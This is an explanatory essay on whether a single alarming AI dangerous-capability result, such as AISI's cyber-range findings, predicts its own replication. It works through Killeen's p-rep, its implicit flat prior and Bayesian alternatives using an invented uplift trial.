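# Can one surprising dangerous-capability result predict its own replication, and how much prior evidence does it need?

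## What an alarming test result claims, and what would count as repeating it

Companies that build large AI models, and some governments, run dangerous-capability evaluations on them. These test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous virus. Occasionally a model unexpectedly succeeds where every earlier model failed, and people who read about the result often have to act before anyone has repeated the test. They need an estimate of the replication probability, which is the chance that a repeat gives a result that counts as the same under a stated rule. Psychologists and statisticians have argued since 2005 about whether one can compute this probability from a single study, and most of that argument concerns what one has to assume about the effect beforehand.

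The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a recent case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test was AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times with its safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

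Few people would doubt that the same model could succeed a thirteenth time on the same network. Other surprising results are less consistent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed 16 steps on average. Ten more attempts might produce one success, or five. The range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended system. Repeating the result could therefore mean succeeding again on that range or succeeding in a setting with real consequences.

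### Capability tests and uplift trials

Evaluators worry about a fairly small set of abilities. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous hacking, self-replication and strategic deception. Evaluators test for them in several ways. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, people try to coax harmful output from a model and usually stop once they get it. A cyber range gives a success rate over repeated runs.

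Developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators before they release a model. Those evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An outsider trying to repeat a company's alarming result would presumably face the same limits.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that none of these methods measures how much a model adds to what a determined person could already do with a search engine. They want more uplift trials, which compare people who have AI access with people who do not. They also recommend a condition in which the model works alone, to distinguish real collaboration from a person merely passing on the model's answer. They express the result as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people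 with AI divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. If nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with help, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a flag for a new capability.

In one such trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so participants in trials like these work on safe substitute tasks. Applying the results to the real task requires a separate assumption, which repeating the same trial will not test.

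### An invented trial

Suppose eighty people without laboratory training attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Forty of them, picked at random, may use an AI model and the web, and the other forty may use only the web. Sixteen people succeed in the group with AI and eight in the group without it. The success rates are 40% and 20%, so the difference is 20 percentage points and U is 2.

Another eighty people would have given a somewhat different answer. The **standard error** measures how much: it is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample of this size and the true value. For two separate groups it comes from each group's success rate and size:

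√(0.4 × 0.6 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) = √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Intervals built this way would contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials. Here the interval runs from 0.4 to 39.6 points, which includes both a negligible effect and a huge one. Benchmark scores have standard errors too, but Evan Miller noted in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that question-and-answer evaluations of language models seldom included them.

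The **z score** is the estimate divided by its standard error, so z = 20/10 = 2.0. The **p-value** is the probability of a z score at least that far from zero if the AI made no difference. In a two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions, p is about .046. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below .05, so this one is just significant.

The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the AI did nothing. It is easy to misread as an answer to the replication question, but it is neither the probability that the AI does nothing nor the probability that a second trial would agree with the first. Calculating those probabilities requires a **prior**, a probability distribution over the possible true effects that represents what one believed before the trial. Someone who has seen five careful trials with no uplift will have a prior concentrated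 near zero, while someone who knows nothing about the subject will have a very wide one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible effect by the probability of the data given that effect, then rescales the results so that they total 1. This produces the **posterior**, the distribution of belief after the trial.

A forecast of the next trial must also account for that trial's own sampling error. The **predictive distribution** is the distribution of results to expect in a future study, given the data and the prior. It combines the results the new trial could produce under each possible true effect, weighted by how plausible that effect is under the posterior. If the posterior and the trial noise both follow bell curves, their variances add, so with a posterior standard deviation of s points and a new trial as precise as the old one, the predictive standard deviation is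 √(s² + 10²). A replication probability is the share of the predictive distribution that falls in the region where a result counts as "the same", so it depends as much on where one draws that region as on the prior.

### What the repeat has to match

Researchers have never agreed on a single rule for what counts as a successful replication. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 49 large replication projects and 97 methodological papers and found 50 different measures. The choice of rule can greatly change the success rate, which was 36%, 39%, 47% or 68% for the same set of a hundred psychology replications, according to the abstract Gelman quoted in *new paper on psychology replication* (2015).

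Four rules for what counts as a replication matter most for an uplift trial. The loosest requires only that the repeat find an effect of the same sign. This is the sense of replication behind p-rep, an estimate the psychologist Peter Killeen proposed in 2005. A stricter rule also requires the effect to be significant again. A third, which might be all a safety team cares about, requires the repeat to fall on the same side of a threshold for action, whatever its p-value. The fourth requires an effect of similar size, for instance a new estimate inside the first trial's 95% interval. The table applies all four rules to five possible outcomes of an equal-sized repeat of the invented trial, again with a standard error of 10. The threshold of 15 points is also invented.

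| Difference in the repeat | Same sign | Significant again | Above 15 points | Inside 0.4 to 39.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 points | no | no | no | no |
| 5 points | yes | no | no | yes |
| 17 points | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 25 points | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 45 points | yes | yes | yes | no |

The repeat in the 17-point row comes within 3 points of the original but fails under the significance rule, because with this standard error a difference must reach 19.6 points to count. Yet researchers have used this rule more than any other. Heyard and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 44 of 50 psychology replications were judged by whether the two studies' results matched in significance. The verdict also depends on details of method. Some analysts would pool the two groups before computing the standard error, which for the original trial of eighty people gives 10.2 points and a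 p-value of .051, so the original result would no longer be significant. Sample size matters even more. A repeat with a hundred times as many people would have a standard error of about 1 point, so an uplift of 2 points, too small to alarm anyone, could count as "significant again".

The same-sign rule has a similar weakness, since an uplift of half a point passes. The threshold rule seems the most useful for decisions about a model, provided someone has fixed the threshold in advance. FORRT, a group that publishes guidance on replication, lists a similar method called minimum effect testing, which checks whether the repeat's effect differs significantly from the smallest effect that would support the original claim. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about harm. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. The invented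 trial's U of 2 is below that threshold, so its original result would not count as alarming.

### The same test again, or a new one

The kind of repeat discussed so far copies the original test. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* calls this a direct replication, in which the methods and measures are as close to the earlier study's as possible. The chapter uses "conceptual replication" for a study that deliberately changes something to see whether the effect generalizes.

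A direct replication with an AI model can use the same model, tasks and prompts, and there are no new people to recruit. Results still vary because models usually pick their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. A rerun shows how large this variation is, but not how the model would perform on tasks outside the set. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which Executive Gov summarizes as an estimate for the broader population of similar questions.

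Two tests of "the same model" may use different checkpoints, or saved versions, of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, received a few weeks after the April result, succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older one. Luck could explain that gap with so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that the older one had not, so AISI was probably right to read the change as a real gain. Treating the second test as a replication of the first would therefore mean comparing two different models with the same name. Tests can also differ in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out a model's best performance. AISI found that scores on its ranges were still rising at the largest computing budget it allowed, 100 million tokens (the word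 fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

The invented trial's standard error of ten points covers only chance differences in which eighty people took part. It leaves out any change in the true effect when another team uses other tasks, recruits other novices or tests a later version of the model. The online textbook chapter *Probability of Replication* separates exact replications, in which both studies estimate one true effect, θ, from extensions, in which each study has its own θ, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. This τ is the heterogeneity, or how much the true effect varies from study to study. *How to Tell When a Result Will Replicate* (2022) argues that ordinary significance tests are overconfident because they ignore this variation between experiments.

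### One effect, or a field of them

The word "probability" is also ambiguous, as the psychologist Jeff Miller pointed out in 2009. *Probability of Replication* restates his distinction. The individual replication probability is how often one particular study would come out significant in the same direction if researchers ran it again. This is the repeat's power, the chance that a trial of a given size reaches significance when the effect has a given true size. The aggregate replication probability is how often an exact repeat would succeed if the original were picked at random from all the significant results in a research area.

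The aggregate figure has a formula. Let π be the share of tested effects in the field that are real, and α the significance level, usually .05. If every study has the same power, the rate is approximately

(π × power² + (1 − π) × α² / 2) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

The denominator counts every significant first study, whether or not the effect is real. The numerator counts those that are significant again in the same direction when repeated. A real effect produces both results with probability power². A null effect can produce them only by chance, and the second result must point the same way as the first, which is where the 2 comes from.

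A reader of one alarming report wants the individual probability, which is the harder of the two to estimate because it depends on the unknown true effect. Miller used the observed effect instead. The chapter shows that this leaves a wide range of plausible values for the repeat's power unless the first p-value was very small, and .046 is not. Another objection in the chapter is that the method treats the study in isolation, although a result from a field with many real effects deserves more confidence than the same numbers from a field with few. One suggested remedy is to replace π with a prior probability for the effect in question, based on what people knew before the study. Little such knowledge exists for uplift trials. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the existing trials, including studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and complained of inadequate samples, missing control conditions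 and methods too inconsistent to compare. These trials therefore provide little basis for estimating how often such effects are real.

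## Killeen's p-rep: predicting a replication from one result

Killeen's *An Alternative to Null-Hypothesis Significance Tests*, published in *Psychological Science*, proposed replacing p-values and tests of the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect is zero. Killeen called psychology's attachment to these tests an "unfortunate historical commitment". He thought researchers could estimate directly whether an effect would show up again.

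The prior was the obstacle, because people who start from different priors reach different conclusions about the true effect. Killeen's abstract refers to a "Bayesian dilemma", which he hoped to escape by predicting the next result directly from the observed one, without drawing conclusions about the true effect. Researchers can observe the result of a repeat, unlike the true effect, so perhaps they could forecast that result without beliefs about the true effect.

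Killeen also chose the same-sign rule over the significance rule, which counts a p-value of .04 followed by one of .06 as a failure. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected, in Replication Index's *P-REP (2005-2009)* (2017), that this only moves the arbitrary cutoff. Under the same-sign rule, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations followed by one of −0.05 counts as a failure, even though the two results are practically the same in small samples.

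### The derivation

Let δ be the true effect, d₁ the effect that the first study observed, and d₂ the effect that an equal-sized repeat will observe. Each observed effect is the true effect plus a sampling error:

d₁ = δ + e₁

d₂ = δ + e₂

The first equation rearranges to δ = d₁ − e₁, so the true effect is the observed effect minus its error. Substituting this into the second equation removes δ:

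d₂ = d₁ − e₁ + e₂

The difference between the repeat and the original is therefore one sampling error minus another. Each error has variance σ², where σ is the standard error of one study. The errors are independent, so their variances add even though the errors are subtracted. The difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2 × σ, or about 1.41 standard errors.

This makes the forecast for d₂ a bell curve centred on d₁, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The chance that the repeat has the same sign as the original is the share of that curve on the same side of zero as d₁:

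p-rep = Φ(|d₁| / (√2 × σ)) = Φ(|z| / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the original study's z score. The bars take the absolute value of z, so its sign does not matter. Iverson, Lee and Wagenmakers noted in *prep Misestimates the Probability of Replication* that some publications left the bars out. With 25 people per group and an observed effect of −2 standard deviations, the formula without the bars gives a p-rep below .00001, although a second negative result is almost certain.

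Killeen's example has 12 people in each of two groups and an observed effect of half a standard deviation. With n people per group, the sampling variance of such an effect is roughly 2/n. Killeen replaced n with n − 2 to correct for small samples, which gives 2/10 = 0.2. Doubling this gives 0.4, whose square root is 0.632. Dividing 0.5 by 0.632 gives 0.79, and Φ(0.79) is .785, so the estimated chance that a repeat finds an effect in the same direction is 78.5%. The same data give a two-tailed p-value of about .26, which most psychologists would have treated as no finding.

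The √2 accounts for the extra uncertainty in Killeen's example, where the researcher knows only the observed effect and not the true one. Schimmack thought it was a mistake. A simulation on Replication Index confirmed that if the true effect is half a standard deviation, a repeat of this size comes out positive about 86% of the time, but that figure depends on knowing the true effect.

Uncertainty about the true uplift lowers the chance of a positive repeat, as the invented trial with an estimate of 20 points and a standard error of 10 shows. If the true uplift were exactly 20, a repeat would come out positive 97.7% of the time. The chance would be 84% if the true uplift were 10, and 99.9% if it were 30. Someone who considers 10 and 30 equally likely would average those two figures and get 92%. This is below 97.7% because the chance cannot exceed 100%, so a true uplift 10 points below the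 estimate lowers it much more than one 10 points above raises it. *Killeen’s Probability of Replication and Predictive Probabilities* (Lecoutre, Lecoutre and Poitevineau, 2010) also explains p-rep as an average over possible true effects.

Treating 10 and 30 as equally likely, though, already assumes something about uplift. Centring the forecast on d₁ works only if the first study was as likely to overestimate the true effect as to underestimate it, which amounts to a flat prior. The true effect no longer appears in the formula, but the formula still depends on this assumption about it. Killeen designed p-rep to avoid the Bayesian dilemma, but Lecoutre and his coauthors classify it as a Bayesian probability and remark that it was the first one that psychology journals reported routinely.

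### When the true effect varies between studies

So far both studies have shared a single δ. Killeen also allowed for heterogeneity. If true effects vary with standard deviation τ, each study departs from the overall average for two reasons, sampling error and its own local circumstances. The variance for each study becomes σ² + τ², and the doubling applies to the whole sum:

p-rep = Φ(|d₁| / √(2(σ² + τ²)))

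Recruiting more people reduces σ² but not τ², so for a given observed effect, p-rep cannot exceed Φ(|d₁| / (√2 × τ)), however large the two studies are.

Suppose the true uplift varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecast for a repeat of the invented trial then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (100 + 100)) = 20 points, and p-rep falls from .92 to .84. If both trials were enormous and the first still showed 20 points, p-rep would return to .92 at most.

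This version of the formula is more realistic, but it weakens the claim that p-rep needs only one study. A single uplift trial by one team can't show how much the effect varies between teams, so τ has to come from other studies or from judgement. Lecoutre and his coauthors similarly think that a forecast for what they call broad replications, in which researchers change something about the experiment, would need an informative prior that takes the changes into account. Anyone who calculates p-rep from a p-value, as most users did, in effect sets τ to zero and forecasts an exact repeat.

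### Killeen's check against existing studies

Killeen compared p-rep with the results of three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, to see whether it predicts replication. In one, on heart rate and aggressive behaviour, 70% of the studies had found a negative relation, and the median p-rep was .71. He claimed only that the three comparisons gave p-rep "face validity", meaning that its values looked sensible.

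Even that may be generous, because p-rep is meant to be the chance that a repeat agrees with the original. If 70% of the studies in a field find a negative relation, two studies picked at random will both be negative 49% of the time and both positive 9% of the time, so they will agree in sign 58% of the time. That looks like the fairer comparison, and a median of .71 is well above it. The comparison is rough, because the studies differed in size and method.

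Schimmack found a similar gap in a simulation on Replication Index, where every study had 20 participants and the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations. The median p-rep was 62%, but pairs of studies agreed in sign 56% of the time. In about a fifth of the agreeing pairs, both studies had the sign wrong.

A match between two averages would also be little evidence that individual forecasts are accurate. A weather forecaster who announced a 70% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, would pass the same test. Killeen proposed p-rep for single studies, so the useful check would be to calculate it for many studies and see whether those with high values replicated more often and at about the predicted rate.

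### Four forecasts for the invented trial

For an exact repeat of the uplift trial, the forecast is a bell curve centred on 20 points with a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or 14.1 points. The same curve gives the chance that the repeat counts as a replication under each of the four rules.

| Rule for the repeat | Forecast chance |
|---|---|
| Same sign (p-rep) | .92 |
| Same sign and significant again | .51 |
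| Above the threshold of 15 points | .64 |
| Inside the original interval, 0.4 to 39.6 points | .83 |

The second figure is only slightly above one half because a repeat needs an uplift of at least 19.6 points to be significant, and the forecast is centred on 20. Any result that only just reaches significance has about an even chance of doing so again in an equal-sized repeat, even on p-rep's favourable assumptions. Adding heterogeneity hardly changes this chance, since it widens the curve but leaves the centre at 20, so about half the area is still above 19.6.

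A replication probability of .92 is the probability that a second trial would find any uplift above zero. A safety team reading that figure in a report might well assume that the second trial would confirm the alarming finding. If the team would act only on an uplift of 15 points or more, the relevant figure is the probability of an uplift that large, .64.

### A rescaled p-value

Killeen gave a spreadsheet formula that calculates p-rep from the p-value alone. He also gave an approximation that works on a pocket calculator:

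p-rep ≈ 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(2/3))

The exact formula and the approximation both use the one-tailed p-value, which counts only differences in the observed direction and is half the usual two-tailed value. For the invented trial, the one-tailed p-value is about .023, and both formulas give a p-rep of .92.

Since p is the only input, p-rep is a one-to-one transformation of the p-value, and ranking studies by either gives the same order. The change of scale may make a result easier to grasp, but it adds no evidence. The next table uses values that Lecoutre and colleagues calculated for large samples.

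| Two-tailed p-value | p-rep | Chance of same sign and p below .05 |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .683 | .182 |
| .20 | .818 | .316 |
| .10 | .878 | .412 |
| .05 | .917 | .500 |
| .01 | .966 | .668 |
| .001 | .990 | .827 |

They also worked out a version for small samples, which replaces the bell curve with the slightly wider t distribution, but it makes little difference. With 10 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent observations available to estimate the spread), a p-value of .05 gives a p-rep of .927 instead of .917.

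P-rep makes weak results sound strong. Killeen suggested that an assistant professor, who cannot risk many failures, might choose research where p-rep is typically above .8, and that a tenured risk-taker might accept values around .6. A p-rep of .8 corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about .23, and .6 to about .72. He also hoped that editors would relax their standards for important but uncertain work if it came with "so precise a warning label".

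The ordinary p-value can also be read as a forecast. Under the same flat prior, one minus the one-tailed p-value is the chance that an extremely large repeat would have the same sign. For the uplift trial this is .977, which is higher than p-rep because such a large repeat would have almost no sampling error of its own, leaving only the error in the first trial.

### Adoption by *Psychological Science*

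*Psychological Science* quickly took up the idea and in 2005 began asking contributors to calculate p-rep in place of the p-value, according to *prep: an agony in five fits* (2009), a polemic by Iverson, Lee, Wagenmakers and Zhang. Schimmack cites the journal's author guidelines of 2006, when James Cutting was editor.

The policy's exact end date is less clear. Schimmack wrote that Cutting encouraged p-rep from 2006 to 2009, and that interest faded after statistical criticism and the arrival of a new editor. But Robert Kail took over from Cutting in 2007, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Kail Assumes Editorship of Psychological Science*. Kail expected articles accepted by his own team to start appearing late that year. In *A model-averaging approach to replication* (2010), critics of p-rep still described the journal as recommending it over traditional methods. Even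 allowing for publication delays, the recommendation seems to have lasted at least a year after the change of editor, so the criticism probably had more to do with the journal eventually dropping it than the new editor did.

The policy seems to have changed little about what the journal published. Schimmack noted that most of the published p-rep values convert to p-values below .05, so authors and editors were evidently still selecting for significance. The policy ended only a few years before psychology's replication crisis, when several famous findings failed to replicate. By then hardly anyone mentioned p-rep, although it was meant to predict such failures.

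### What authors and readers made of it

Lecoutre and his coauthors examined every article with statistical results in the October 2006 and October 2007 issues. Of 27 articles, 20 reported p-rep. It replaced the p-value in 11 of these and appeared beside it in the other nine. Eight of the 20 gave p-rep only for their significant results, which defeats the purpose of a measure meant to make the significance line less important.

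They then recalculated the values. The published figures appeared to be wrong in 10 of the 20 articles, and were always too low. Eight of those ten matched the result of putting the two-tailed p-value into a formula that requires the one-tailed value, although Killeen had explicitly told readers to halve the two-tailed figure. In the invented trial, this mistake would turn .92 into .88. The error is small and conservative, but it suggests that many authors were copying a formula without thinking much about what it measured. Only six of the 20 articles mentioned Killeen's paper, and only three defined p-rep. One of those three defined it as "the probability of replicating an effect of this size", which is wrong because p-rep does not take the size of the repeat's effect into account.

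Readers probably didn't understand p-rep any better. When Lecoutre's team informally asked psychology researchers to comment on one of these articles, none had heard of the practice. Most guessed that p-rep was the chance of getting about the same result again, which for a significant finding would mean another significant finding.

Lecoutre and colleagues describe a more careful experiment from 1993 that suggests why this guess comes so naturally. Two researchers gave 50 psychologists, all experienced in analysing data, the result of a study with a two-tailed p-value of .05. They asked how likely a repeat was to find a positive difference, and then how likely it was to find one that was also significant. Under a flat prior the answers are .92 and about .50. Half of the participants gave similar numbers for both, and about a third gave exactly the same number. These participants did not distinguish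 between two questions whose answers differ by more than 40 percentage points. They were not misreading Killeen, because the study was done twelve years before p-rep existed.

Professional statisticians may have the same difficulty. In a later study, 25 statisticians from French pharmaceutical companies and 20 psychologists saw an experiment's results at the halfway point and predicted the final results. Most did not distinguish between predicting the size of the difference and predicting the test statistic.

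Lecoutre and his coauthors wanted researchers to report the chance of a significant repeat alongside p-rep. They also wanted researchers to use such forecasts for planning, for instance to decide how many people a new study needs or whether to abandon one that is unlikely to reach a conclusion. They doubted that verbal warnings would do much to prevent the confusion, because such warnings had done little to prevent confusion about p-values.

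### How much p-rep varies

The 2009 polemic went further, calling the statistic misnamed, commonly miscalculated, misapplied outside a narrow scope, and too variable to trust. The October issues contain examples of both miscalculation and misapplication. Two articles gave a p-rep for tests that compared several groups at once, where the result has no single direction that a repeat could share. In a few other cases, authors reported values below .5, which the correct formula cannot produce. They had observed a negative difference and calculated the chance of a positive one.

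This variability matters most to someone who has only one result. Two repeats of the same experiment can produce very different p-reps, because each p-rep depends on an observed effect that includes sampling error. Iverson and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people per group and a true effect of one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The average p-rep was about .90, and one standard deviation on either side of it spanned about .80 to 1.00.

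Schimmack suggested giving the forecast a confidence interval. For a study with a p-value of .048, he calculated the chance of a positive repeat at each end of the 95% interval for the effect. It was 52% at the lower end and practically 100% at the upper end. The invented uplift trial has almost the same p-value and the same range, which the single figure of .92 doesn't show. A positive repeat is about as likely as a negative one if the true uplift is 0.4 points, and nearly certain if it is 39.6 points.

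The same formula also overstates the chance of replication when there is no effect. Suppose that an AI model adds nothing to what novices can do with the web, and that many teams run a trial on it. A repeat of any one trial has a 50% chance of agreeing with it in sign. But half of the trials would have a two-tailed p-value below .50, which corresponds to a p-rep above .68 in the table above. One trial in twenty would have a p-rep above .917.

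Selective publication makes this worse, as Killeen acknowledged. Schimmack imagined a hundred teams studying an effect of exactly zero and publishing only positive differences. About fifty papers would support the false conclusion that the effect is positive, and none would report a p-rep below .5. Someone who read one of those papers could not tell from its p-rep that about fifty other teams had found negative differences.

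## The flat prior inside p-rep and what prior knowledge changes

p-rep depends only on the observed effect and its standard error, so two people looking at the same trial get the same figure, even if one has never heard of the treatment and the other has seen it fail twenty times. Killeen saw this independence from prior beliefs as an advantage, but Macdonald argued in a 2005 reply in *Psychological Science* that it makes the figure wrong. Lecoutre and colleagues cite that reply for the point that a probability of replication may have no definite value without a specified prior.

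### A researcher who tests effects that do not exist

Macdonald imagined a researcher who runs randomized trials of supernatural phenomena, none of which exist. The true effect is always zero, so a repeat agrees in sign with the original only half the time, as it would for an AI model that adds nothing. Yet p-rep is above .5 for all of these trials. If a telepathy experiment produced the same numbers as the invented uplift trial, an estimate of 20 points with a standard error of 10, its p-rep would be .92, but the chance of a second positive result would still be .50.

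All of Killeen's premises hold for this researcher. Each observed effect is the true effect plus an error, the errors come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the error in one trial is independent of the error in the next. But the conclusion is false, so at least one step in the argument must be invalid.

The mistake is in the line d₂ = d₁ − e₁ + e₂. Killeen put in the observed value for d₁, here 20, but still treated e₁ as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. That was a fair description of e₁ before the trial. Afterwards, the researcher knows that the true effect is 0 and the observed effect is 20, so e₁ must have been 20. The line becomes d₂ = 20 − 20 + e₂ = e₂, so the forecast for the repeat is centred on zero.

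Most researchers are less certain than this one, but they need the same correction. An estimate of 20 points can come from a large true effect, or from a small one and a lucky sample. How much of the 20 points to attribute to luck depends on how common large effects are, which is what a prior describes. Even a simulation of replication requires choosing a distribution of true effects to draw from.

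Part of Killeen's algebra holds without a prior. Before anyone has seen either result, the difference between two exact repeats has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, whatever the true effect is. Over many pairs of studies, about 83% of the second estimates therefore fall inside the first study's 95% interval. Lecoutre and colleagues note that this figure can describe either the long run of pairs, in which both results vary, or the repeat of one particular study whose result is already known. In the second case, the 83% depends on a flat prior.

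Across all of the supernatural researcher's trials, 83% of repeats land inside the original interval. The figure is 95% after a first result of exactly zero, but only 48% after a first result two standard errors above zero. People pay attention to an alarming result because it is far from zero, so the average over all pairs is the wrong figure to give them.

### Fisher's fiducial argument

Ronald Fisher, who did most to popularize the p-value, had tried something very similar decades earlier. His fiducial argument starts from the fact that the observed effect minus the true effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, whatever the true effect is. Fisher then held the observed effect fixed at its measured value and treated the true effect as the uncertain quantity, with a bell curve centred on the observed effect. This appeared to give a posterior without a prior.

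Killeen derived p-rep without specifying a distribution for the true effect, but Macdonald showed that his derivation implies one, so anyone who accepts p-rep must also accept that distribution. Suppose that researchers plan n repeats instead of one and want to forecast their average effect. By Killeen's reasoning, the forecast is centred on the observed effect, d₁, with variance σ² + σ²/n, where the first term comes from error in the original study and the second from error in the average of the repeats. As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the average approaches the true effect. The forecast then becomes a bell curve for the true effect, centred on d₁ with standard deviation σ. For the invented trial, the curve is centred on 20 points with a standard deviation of 10.

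A Bayesian can reach the same curve only by starting from a flat prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1958 that, with one unknown quantity, Fisher's argument is either inconsistent or equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with a flat prior. So Fisher and Killeen implicitly used a prior, and the natural defence is that a flat one is the right choice for somebody who knows nothing.

More than one prior can represent "knowing nothing" about how much an AI model helps. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at a task unaided. Doubling that rate gives 40%, and doubling it again gives 80%. Someone who spreads belief evenly over percentage points thinks the success rate with the model is twice as likely to be between 40% and 80% as between 20% and 40%, because the first range is twice as wide. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the number of doublings thinks the two ranges are equally likely.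 These two people will make different forecasts from the same data.

A flat prior that extends forever in both directions is also improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite instead of 1. A difference between two success rates can't exceed 100 points, so one could make the prior proper by cutting it off at −100 and 100, and the invented trial's p-rep would still be .92. The forecast is inflated because so much of the prior's weight lies on large effects. Macdonald cites a sensible rule from another statistician, Anthony O'Hagan, who would restrict improper priors to cases where every reasonable prior leads to much the same posterior, which isn't true of the invented trial.

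### Putting a prior into the formula

Doros and Geier, in another of the 2005 replies, derived p-rep explicitly as a Bayesian forecast. Their derivation, which Iverson and colleagues follow in an appendix, also shows what happens when the prior isn't flat. The prior for the true effect is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. (Earlier, τ stood for the variation between studies.) The observed effect d has standard error σ.

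The first step is to combine the prior with the result. When two bell curves are multiplied, their precisions add, where precision means one divided by the variance. The result has precision 1/σ² and the prior has precision 1/τ². Define

θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The posterior for the true effect is then a bell curve centred on θ × d with variance θ × σ². The estimate has moved from d towards zero, and statisticians call this pull towards the prior **shrinkage**. It is stronger when the study is noisy, because a large σ makes θ small.

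The second step is to add the sampling error of the repeat, which has variance σ². The forecast for the repeat is therefore centred on θ × d with variance σ² × (1 + θ). The chance that it has the same sign as the original is

Φ(|z| × θ / √(1 + θ))

As the prior widens, θ approaches 1 and the formula approaches Φ(|z| / √2), which is p-rep. As the prior narrows to a spike at zero, θ approaches 0 and the formula approaches Φ(0) = .5 whatever the data, as in the case of the supernatural researcher. Killeen and Macdonald were in effect describing the two ends of one scale, and most real forecasts belong somewhere between them.

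For the invented trial, suppose that τ is 10 points, as it would be for someone who thinks that about two thirds of true uplifts lie within 10 points of zero and 95% within 20. With σ also 10, θ is 100 / 200 = 0.5. The estimate shrinks from 20 points to 10, so this person expects that half of the observed uplift was luck. The forecast for the repeat has a variance of 100 × 1.5 = 150 and a standard deviation of 12.2 points. The chance of the same sign is Φ(10 / 12.2), or .79. The chance that the repeat reaches the 19.6 points needed to be significant again is .22.

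The next table repeats the calculation for other priors and for all four rules about what counts as a replication.

| Prior for the true uplift | Centre of forecast | Same sign | Significant again | Above 15 points | Inside 0.4 to 39.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 points | .92 | .51 | .64 | .83 |
| τ = 20 points | 16 points | .88 | .39 | .53 | .84 |
| τ = 10 points | 10 points | .79 | .22 | .34 | .78 |
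| τ = 5 points | 4 points | .64 | .08 | .16 | .63 |

The same-sign figure is the highest of the four in every row but the least useful to a safety team. With τ at 5 points, a repeat is still more likely than not to be positive, but its chance of exceeding the 15-point action threshold falls from .64 to .16. A second trial of the same size would have about a 1 in 13 chance of a significant positive result.

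Heterogeneity hardly affected the chance of a significant repeat, because it left the forecast centred on 20 points. A prior moves the centre.

One way to judge whether a given τ is reasonable is to convert it into an equivalent number of trial participants. A bell-curve prior with a spread of 10 points contains the same information as one earlier trial of eighty people that found no difference. A spread of 5 points is equivalent to four such trials, or 320 people. So a single null result from an eighty-person trial that measured the same thing is enough to lower the same-sign forecast from .92 to .79. The forecast reaches .90 only if τ is at least 27 points. Anyone who quotes a forecast that high is assuming that about a third of the true effects in this field are larger than 27 points in either direction.

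Prior knowledge doesn't always lower the forecast. The formula assumes a prior centred on zero, but other evidence, such as results from older models, may justify centring it elsewhere. If earlier evidence suggested an uplift of about 20 points with a spread of 5, the new trial would be consistent with it, and the chance of a positive repeat would be .97, higher than p-rep.

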